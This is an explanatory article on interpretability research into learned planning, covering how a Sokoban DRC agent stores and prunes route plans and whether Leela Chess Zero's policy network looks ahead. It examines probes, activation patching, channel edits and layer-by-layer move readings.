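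Bush and colleagues collected other examples of the decoded plan changing before the agent acted on it. Sometimes the plan first showed a short route for a box that would have blocked the agent's way, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan switched to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but kept the longer route in others. The plan showed routes from boxes to targets even on boards that didn't contain the agent.

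These hand-picked drawings are their main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions but tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't search. Which view is right depends on how the network's weights produce the map.

### Sending the agent the long way round

The probes also provide a way to edit the map. Each label $k$ has its own list of probe weights $w_k$, and adding these to a square's numbers $g$ raises the score of that label:

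$$g' = g + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues built levels that offer a short route and a long one. In some, the agent can take either route to the part of the board that contains the boxes. In others, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They designed 25 levels of each kind, and rotated and reflected them to make 200.

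At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

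| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box route: probe weights | Box route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's path worked surprisingly often. Their 27.8% success rate is an average over five random probes with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in over two-thirds of the levels. Random edits probably worked this often because these levels have only two routes, so an edit that merely spoils the short one will often send the agent down the long one. The box result in the final layer is better evidence, because random edits almost never sent the box the long way, while edits with the probe's weights did so in four levels out of five.

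Leaving out the "never" part of the edit made both kinds of edit less successful, but it hurt the edits to the agent's path far more. The path edits therefore depended heavily on marking squares to avoid, while the box edits depended more on the direction of the first push. The strength of the edit also mattered, because a weak edit changed too little and a strong one disrupted play, as McGrath and colleagues had feared when they decided against editing AlphaZero.

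In the examples that Bush and colleagues plot, they added a direction only at the start of the long route, but a few steps later the probe decoded a path along the rest of it. The network had apparently completed the route from the edited square.

An edit that makes an agent take a worse route may simply have damaged its play, so Bush and colleagues tried to improve the agent's play instead. They made 200 more levels, each with a corridor that the agent must not seal. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough. The researchers then skipped the thinking steps and edited the map of its plan. One edit marked the box at the corridor's mouth with a push that would move it out of the way. Another left the box alone and marked the entrance as a square that the agent would step onto.

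Both edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise always failed, but they worked in different layers. Marking the entrance was highly successful in the second layer, where marking the box did no better than a random edit. Marking the box worked much better in the final layer. The entrance result is more interesting because it is what one would expect if the agent looks ahead. The agent has to keep the entrance clear to step into the corridor, and it chose a different first push even though nobody had edited the box's square.

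### Labels that a probe can read but the agent barely uses

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted an edit that could change any step on ordinary, difficult levels. Adding a fixed list of weights raises a label's score by the same amount everywhere, which can be too little in one position and too much in another. Their edit instead raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + p \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

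Here $h$ is the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, $p$ is the probe's list of weights for the label, and $h \cdot p$ is the label's current score. Take a hidden state of only two numbers, with $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 28$:

1. The current score is $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 3$, which is 25 short of 28.
2. The squared length of $p$ is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so the fraction is $25/25 = 1$.
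3. The edit adds $p$ once, which gives $h' = (4, 4)$.
4. The new score is $4 \times 3 + 4 \times 4 = 28$.

Bush and colleagues' edit would give the same result in this case, since it always adds $p$ once. But from $h = (-3, -4)$, the score starts at −25, and adding $p$ once raises it only to 0. Taufeeque and colleagues' edit adds $p$ 2.12 times and again reaches 28. If the score is already 28, their edit changes nothing, whereas adding $p$ would raise it to 53. Their edit is also the smallest change that reaches the chosen score, because moving $h$ at right angles to $p$ doesn't change the score. For the direction labels, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

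They then measured how often an edit changed the agent's action accordingly, and called this the causal effect. For each label they tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the one that worked best.

| Label | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
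| Next box the agent will push | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe can predict the next box slightly better than it can predict the agent's direction, and it predicts both reasonably well. But editing either forecast hardly ever changed what the agent did. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might have concluded that the agent follows all of these forecasts.

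Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits to a box's direction often failed when they would have pushed the box somewhere it couldn't usefully leave, such as against a wall. So an edit counts as a success in the last column if it works for any of the alternatives. But extra tries raise the success rate even if bad pushes don't cause the failures. Three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, and three at 7.1% would do so about 20% of the time. Both figures are close to the best-case results, so the last column isn't much evidence that bad pushes explain the failures.

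The agent may still use these labels despite the low numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, and they suggest that the rest of the hidden state still contained contradictory information. Alternatively, the agent may work out the next box from the map of box pushes whenever it needs to. The label would then be a by-product, and editing it would not change the map or the agent's play.

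### Why the results for the agent's path differ

Editing the agent's path worked in 98.8% of Bush and colleagues' levels, but only 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. The two experiments tested different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

In the built levels, either route leads to the same boxes, so the agent can take the longer one and still make the same pushes. On hard levels, the agent usually has to reach a particular side of a particular box, and a different step may conflict with its plan for that box. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this in their own simple levels. In one level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. When they edited its path, it kept to whichever side they chose. Where more routes were possible, editing the agent's direction had less influence, and editing the boxes' directions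 guided it better.

The edits also differed in size and duration. Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short route as "never" throughout the level, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square. An agent that recomputes its map three times per move can quickly undo a small edit. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered the agent onto a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually found and followed a better one.

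Finally, the percentages measure different things. Bush and colleagues measured the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route, which random edits also achieved in 27.8% of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues counted individual actions across about 24,000 test cases, and the change they asked for might make no sense in the position. A smaller difference is that Taufeeque and colleagues' label describes how the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues' describes how it arrives. Bush and colleagues found that one-square probes decoded arrivals somewhat better than departures.

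Most likely, the box map largely determines what the agent does, and the map of the agent's own path matters when the boxes leave it a choice. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view from the maps themselves, which had far fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the agent's own path. One could test this by editing whole routes on the hard levels, or single squares on the built ones, and scoring both experiments the same way.

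### Moving in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. They call this pacing, and suggest that training reinforced it because it gives the network more time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

They collected 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared the map while the agent was circling with the map at the same step of levels where it wasn't. The F1 for box directions was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% in the comparison levels. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 in the comparison levels. This fits the idea that the agent circles when its plan isn't ready, although a poor plan also has more room to improve.

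Giving the agent extra time before it moves provides stronger evidence. When the researchers held it still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. In another experiment, they waited until the agent was about to walk in a circle and held it still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of the levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

They also retrained the agent with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps it spent standing or circling stayed roughly the same. Standing still had replaced circling, which suggests that the agent circled to wait rather than out of clumsiness.

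The extra time helps because the agent otherwise tends to rush. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with those steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. Success dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, but they found little sign that the network represents it. A probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Training may have taught the agent not to push boxes while the map is still changing, and an agent that has to keep moving but isn't ready to push will sometimes end up where it started.

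## Reading the Sokoban agent's planning method from its weights

A probe can find the Sokoban agent's map of future pushes, and an edit can change it, but neither explains how the network computes the map. A network that compares routes could produce the same map as one that defaults to a familiar route. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the DRC agent plans by examining its weights, the fixed numbers that turn one hidden state into the next. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

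Reading the weights has two advantages over probing. It doesn't use a trained decoder, which might itself compute some of the information it appears to find in the agent. The weights are also the same in every level, so researchers can use a mechanism found in them to make predictions about untested levels.

### Ninety-six maps of the board

Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Taking the first number from every square gives a map of the whole board, which researchers call a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye.

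Many turned out to have a plain meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that a box will later leave that square to the right. (In some channels the strong values are negative, and many of the maps sit a square or two out of line with the board, which the researchers corrected for.)

| What the channel marks | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Where a box will move in one direction | 20 |
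| Where the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which together hold the agent's plan. The earlier probes added up information from these channels. Taufeeque and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as a probe that combined all of them.

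People who label maps by eye can see patterns that aren't there, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels with a simple formula for each channel. Predictions based only on the current positions of the boxes, targets and agent had an average correlation of 21% with the box channels. Adding the moves that came later raised this to 66%. The box channels therefore track later moves much more closely than the current board.

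The probes' labels record only the next push from each square, but two boxes may cross the same square at different times, and the channels also store the later push. Suppose one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards. The network stores the second push in a long-term channel, which covers roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Until the first push happens, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. After that push, the suppression ends and the second push moves from the long-term channel into the short-term "down" channel.

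### How the weights build a path

The weights that connect one channel to another come in small grids called kernels. To update a square, the network takes the values on that square and its eight neighbours, multiplies them by the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel, and adds up the results. Here is an idealised kernel from a "box right" channel to itself:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

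The kernel's only non-zero weight is for the neighbour on the left, so it copies every mark one square to the right. This matches how Sokoban works, since a box pushed right moves one square and the agent can push it again from there. Taufeeque and colleagues call kernels like this plan extension kernels and regard them as a transition model, a stored rule for how actions change the game.

The kernels that read the board start a path by marking possible pushes away from each box and possible pushes onto each target. Extension kernels then lengthen the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two segments meet. Other kernels continue a path round a corner by passing a mark from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it. The network subtracts from marks that would otherwise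 extend past walls and targets.

The same kernels also prune bad paths, a process Taufeeque and colleagues call backtracking. If a path runs into a wall, the mark at its end can become strongly negative. The extension kernels carry this negative value back along the path, just as they carried the positive values out, and this weakens the marks along the whole path.

Two good paths may still push the same box in different directions. In the short-term channels, each direction has negative weights to the others on the same square, so the strongest mark weakens the others and soon dominates. The long-term channels are not part of this mutual inhibition, so the network can store a later push there without disrupting the next push.

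### A small board by hand

In this invented level, @ is the agent, B is a box, T is its target and # is a wall. The letters q, r and s mark empty squares, and walls surround the board.

```
@ . . .
. B q r
. s # T
```

The solution is to push the box right twice and then down. Pushing it down first would leave it permanently stuck on s. Suppose the push down nevertheless starts out stronger. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that a mark passes its full value to the next square on a straight path and half its value around a corner, and we follow only the marks on these two routes.

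1. The network marks a push down from B with 6 and a push right from B with 4. Working back from the target, it marks a push down from r with 4.
2. The push right from B extends straight to q and adds 4 there. The push down from r extends backwards round a corner to q and adds 2, so the push right from q has a value of 6. The two halves of the good route have met. The push down from B turns the corner at s, where it gives a push right a value of 3.
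3. A push right from s would run into the wall. The wall subtracts 9, which leaves −6.
4. Values now travel back to the box. The bad route sends back half of −6, so the push down from B falls to 3. The good route sends back 6, so the push right from B rises to 10.
5. The two directions on B compete, each subtracting the other's value. The push right keeps 7, and the push down falls below zero and drops out.

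| Push | Start | Extended | Wall | Sent back | After competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down from B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Right from s | 0 | 3 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Right from B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Right from q | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Down from r | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network next turns the box's route into moves for the agent. Other kernels copy the box's path into the agent channels, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. The agent channels then build a path from the agent to that square. Here the first move is down, and the next-action channels select it.

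The real network starts, extends, prunes and compares paths everywhere at once, rather than one step at a time. It also has to cancel many stray marks that the example leaves out.

### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should reduce the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of chosen channels with what the network would compute from only the previous observation and an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the board, but they lost anything built up over earlier steps.

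| Channels cleared | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

Clearing more channels would probably do more damage whatever they held, so the last row compares equal numbers of channels. Clearing the path channels still did about four times as much damage. The Sokoban agent therefore depends on paths that it carries over from earlier steps. Raiman and colleagues did not test whether OpenAI Five does the same.

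The researchers also edited the channels by hand to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the best-case edits with a probe. That gap is barely larger than the margins of error, and the new test apparently used easier levels, so this is weak evidence that channels are better than probes for steering boxes. For the agent's own path, channel edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

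The researchers tested pruning separately. In one large level, a path running back from the target turned a corner, hit a wall and faded, and another route replaced it. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the path continued through the wall. They then collected similar cases from 512 levels, where a mark had lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring mark turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They expected the lower figure because competition also weakens short-term marks.

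This test is somewhat easy to pass because changing −6 to +6 both removes the signal that prunes the path and adds one that supports it. Setting the value to zero would have shown the effect of removing the pruning signal alone.

The evidence for competition comes from a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. After the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This tests the mechanism directly, but in only one level.

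### Larger boards and other training runs

The account also helps explain why the agent's paths fade after 10 to 15 squares on boards much larger than the 10×10 ones, counting the outer walls, that it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that the kernels were too weak for such distances and multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. The agent could then solve a 40×40 version of a level it had previously managed only at 20×20. With a factor of 1.4, the paths on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and the other marks changed chaotically.

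Larger boards need a trained probe because the network's own output layer accepts only one board size. The researchers had to strengthen more than the path channels' kernels, since scaling those alone worked less well, so fading paths may not be the only problem.

Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition pattern. An automated method found 28 to 38 movement and next-action channels in each of the five networks. In the main network, the competition pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

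These similarities hold for averages over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels plotted for one direction don't show the tidy pattern, though their average does. So the kernel in the example above summarizes the combined effect of many uneven ones.

### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues interpreted the way decoded routes grow and change as a sign of bidirectional search, in which the network extends many routes in parallel from both ends. But they called their evidence that the network evaluates routes "suggestive", because a route can change without the network having evaluated it.

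In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively rejected the idea that the network searches, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or attached a value to each. A probe on a whole layer predicted the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but this estimate probably reflects the number of squares the agent still has to cross. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that matched different plans.

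They had also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm. The agent didn't clearly need more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. This is weak evidence against the agent using search, because different levels can be hard for different search methods.

The weights resolve the first of these doubts, because they show that the network holds two routes for a box at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. It is harder to say what the strength of a route measures. Taufeeque and colleagues call it analogous to a value function. In their slides on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it only "sort of a value function".

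One of their experiments shows why the caution is sensible. They started the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The shorter route is better because the agent's reward falls with every step, but the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network favours the route that connects first, or the one with the stronger signal if both connect at the same time. It usually finds short routes because they take less time to complete.

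A route's strength therefore reflects whether it reaches the target and how soon the network detects this, but not how much reward it would bring. Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also stops at the first route that reaches the goal and never scores the alternatives. The 2024 definition is stricter and requires the network to select the plan with the highest value. The agent meets it only if "reaches the target" counts as a value.

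The evidence also covers only routes for one box at a time. The network handles each box separately, but much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking each other. In one level from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. A network that compared complete solutions should detect that conflict. Pruning and competition are therefore good evidence that the agent searches for routes, which the probes could not show, but they don't show that it compares whole solutions to a level.

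Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They say its internal goal differs slightly from its training reward because it ignores the length of a route.

### What the account leaves out

Twenty-one channels still have no label. The researchers describe them in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important, especially on difficult levels. These channels also seem to carry information about the future, since their correlation with current positions was only 16% and rose to 40% when the researchers added later moves. If the agent has a method for coordinating boxes, part of it could be in these channels.

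Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

The network is also tiny, with 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its layout may matter more than its size, though. The DRC network has a set of numbers for every square of the board, and everything in Sokoban moves one square at a time, so a 3×3 kernel can express a whole rule of the game. OpenAI Five's 4,096 LSTM units don't correspond to places on the Dota 2 map, so a researcher couldn't start by viewing them as pictures.

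## Whether a chess network looks ahead, and whether its move follows

Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a network laid out square by square like the Sokoban agent's, but it plays a much harder game. McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether the one-move-ahead information in AlphaZero's network affects the move it chooses. Later studies of Leela ran that kind of test and found good evidence that information about later moves influences the choice of the present one. They also found thousands of positions in which the network seems to find the winning move partway through its computation but then plays a different one.

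### One pass over the board

Leela normally chooses its moves with a tree search like AlphaZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only its policy network, which reads a position once and gives a probability to every legal move. The network is strong even without search. A bot that plays with a slightly smaller version has reached ratings over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so it was trained to find in one pass what a search finds by trying out moves.

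Leela is a 15-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model has a list of numbers for each word, and Leela has a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention "heads" each give every pair of squares a weight, and each square then takes in information from the others in proportion to those weights.

The network's output score for a move depends only on the numbers at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (its target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores each future move at the squares where that move starts and ends.

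### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

A player can find many good chess moves without looking ahead, so the researchers needed positions where looking ahead matters. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Each side's turn counts as a move, so the rook move is the third.

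They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters instead of about 109 million, gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of 10% or less.
- The main network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The results therefore describe sharp positions that the network solves and may not hold for ordinary ones. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there.

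### Swapping the contents of one square

Their main tool was activation patching, an intervention that replaces part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another position:

1. Make a corrupted copy of the board, with one small change that spoils the winning move. The change adds or removes a pawn, or moves another piece.
2. Run the network on the corrupted board and save its hidden state.
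3. Run the network on the original board, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how much less probable the winning move has become.
5. Repeat this for every square and every layer.

If a swap makes the winning move much less probable, the original numbers held information that the network needed.

If the corrupted board left White's queen under attack, almost any network would react to it, and the test would reveal little about looking ahead. So Jenner and colleagues used the small network again, choosing changes that cut the main network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the small network's output.

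They measured each effect in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds make changes to improbable moves easier to see. A fall from 5% to 1%, for example, is only four percentage points but divides the odds by about five.

In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards necessarily mattered most. In the last layers, the target of the first move mattered most, because the output depends directly on that square. In the middle layers, the target of the third move stood out. In the example, this is h4, which the rook reaches two moves after the first. Swapping the contents of the third move's target at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that swapping the most influential of the 61 other squares in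 each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

When the opponent's reply landed on a separate square, that square showed no such effect. The reason is uncertain, but the paper suggests that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

### From the third move back to the first

Information about the rook's arrival on h4 can affect the knight move only if that information reaches g6, because the output reads the knight move's score from that square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In that head, the first move's target square often gives a large attention weight to the third move's target square, and this weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles.

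They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less. Removing the single weight had a smaller effect in the rest of the puzzles, so the link can be only part of how the network finds these moves.

Other heads seem to carry information in the opposite direction, from the third move to later moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked information from leaving the move's target square through the rook heads, except towards the square the rook came from. The log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continued past the third move. Blocking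 the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. It starts from the target of the first move, $t_1$, and scores every square $y$ as a possible target of the third move, $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

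Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the network's activations for the two squares, $U$, $V$ and $c$ are what the probe learns, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from. The pair reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probes on an untrained network. This baseline shows that the probes predict poorly without a trained network's activations. A larger probe might do better, though a small trained network had already failed to solve the puzzles.

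Jenner has said he would be wary of claims about how the network works if they rested on the probe alone. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, he explains that subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden state often spoils the network's play, but so do random changes. He also says his team had no edit that makes the network switch to a different move they chose. The evidence from Leela is weaker here than that from Sokoban, where researchers wrote a different route into the agent's map and the agent followed it. In Leela, Jenner's team could only break the look-ahead and watch the right move become less likely.

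### Further ahead, and along two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes predicted the more distant moves less accurately. Accuracy on the seventh was low but better than on an untrained network, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

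Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the results differed greatly between groups. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent recaptures on the square where the player just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. If that sequence comes later in the line, the head carries information from the fifth move's target back to the first. The head therefore seems to respond to this type of exchange wherever it occurs. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head is more active in longer lines that don't.

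Jenner and colleagues studied only positions with a single best line, and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about a half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line.

This would happen whether or not the network compared the two lines, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%. If two moves share nearly all of that total, anything that lowers the probability of one must raise the other's. The result is good evidence that the network represents later moves from two lines in the same pass, but search also requires evaluating the outcome of each line and choosing a move on that basis.

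An informal test that Jenner describes to Filan avoids this problem by using the network's value estimate, which doesn't divide a fixed total among the moves. In a few positions with two ways to force checkmate, the estimate stayed high when the researchers interfered with either one alone, but fell when they interfered with both. This suggests that the network registers that either mate is enough to win. The researchers didn't try more positions or publish the test, because finding many suitable puzzles automatically was difficult.

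### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern?

Jenner also described the work on the online forum LessWrong, in a post under the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). A commenter objected that a network could produce all of these results by recognising patterns that span several moves.

In the example, the network might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8 and can't escape to g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes suggest the move when it doesn't work, but with more training it would learn exceptions, such as an enemy knight that guards h4 or a bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so disturbing the information stored there would ruin its choice even if it had never stepped through the moves. The commenter concluded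 that these methods can't separate the two explanations even in principle, because they show that the information is present but not how the network obtained it.

Jenner replied that the difference between a learned pattern and a general algorithm is one of degree. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, or for the mirror image too, or for any piece that lands on g6, or for checkmates along any file. Each of these is more general than the last, and the most general version is an algorithm that works in any position. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He thought the best evidence that it has learned more than the simplest patterns is that the same attention heads do the same job in a wide range of positions.

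The heads that follow piece movements are evidence against the network relying on a large collection of separate patterns, since a rook head works for a rook on any square. Cruz's results fit either a general method or separate patterns. The head in layer 12 works at several distances, as a general method would, but specialises in one type of exchange, as a pattern would. Cruz writes that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

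So far, look-ahead has meant a representation of later moves that helps to choose the present one. A stored pattern that includes "and then the rook goes to h4" would fit that definition, which resolves part of the dispute. The remaining question is whether the network can work out a line that it hasn't learned as a unit.

To test whether a chess network looks ahead, a commenter proposed training one both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. The examples for the second task would leave out one type of checkmate, but the examples for the first would include it. The trained network would know which moves to play in that type of position, but would never have learned that they lead to mate. A network that looks ahead should still predict the mate, because it can follow its own moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns should fail.

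Jenner doubted that the outcome would be so clear. Both tasks would use the same network, so he expected the prediction to carry over for a narrow type of mate in any case. He was much less sure about a broad type, such as all checkmates along the king's home row, so success there would be more informative. A test that combines a familiar attack with a defence that never occurred alongside it in training would also be more informative. A network that follows the line should detect that the mate no longer works, while one that only recognises the attack should play it anyway. Both tests require control over the training games, so neither can be run on a network that others have already trained.

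### Reading a move from every layer

If the network does look ahead in these puzzles, by whatever method, its move still may not follow from what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) tests this by examining which move the network would play if it stopped early.

To read a move after layer 8, for example, the researchers ran the layers up to that point normally and set the contributions of all later layers to zero. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps because the network's output stage is built for numbers on a certain scale. They then passed the values for all 64 squares to the output stage, which turned them into move probabilities as usual. This method is a version of the "logit lens", a technique developed for language models. Unlike a probe, it has no trained parts, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself.

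Applying the output stage to earlier layers could give misleading results, because it was trained to read only the last layer. To check that the moves read from early layers are meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues ran a chess tournament between the layers, which they number from 0.

| Move read from | Rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
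| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2268 |

The ratings rise throughout, so the readings are not noise. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, before the output gave the correct knight sacrifice. Across many positions, the ranking of moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers. The network seems to replace one set of favoured moves with another across its layers, rather than steadily giving more weight to one move.

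### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found that in many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the output doesn't. They call these forgotten puzzles. The table tracks two moves in one of them, where the player wins by sacrificing the queen on c8 and then giving checkmate along the king's home row.

| Layer | Queen takes on c8 (wins) | Queen takes on a7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
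| 0 | 35% | 58% |
| 5 | 73% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 7% |
| 12 | 62% | 12% |
| 13 | 54% | 23% |
| 14 (output) | 29% | 64% |

The sacrifice is the network's first choice at layer 13, but the last layer almost halves its probability and nearly triples the losing move's.

To count such cases, the researchers reapplied Jenner and colleagues' filters and found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and 8,648 that it forgets. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played for it. The totals don't give a failure rate, because they leave out puzzles that no layer solved, but they show that forgetting is common in hard tactical positions.

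About 77% of the forgotten moves give check, 78% capture something, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. The puzzle filters select for sacrifices, so a broader sample of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that sample, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

In almost half of the filtered forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

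### Was the look-ahead working?

A middle layer could favor the right move by luck. In the queen sacrifice above, layer 0 already gave the winning move a 35% probability, but a layer that plays at beginner strength hasn't calculated a mate. It may just favor captures. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles.

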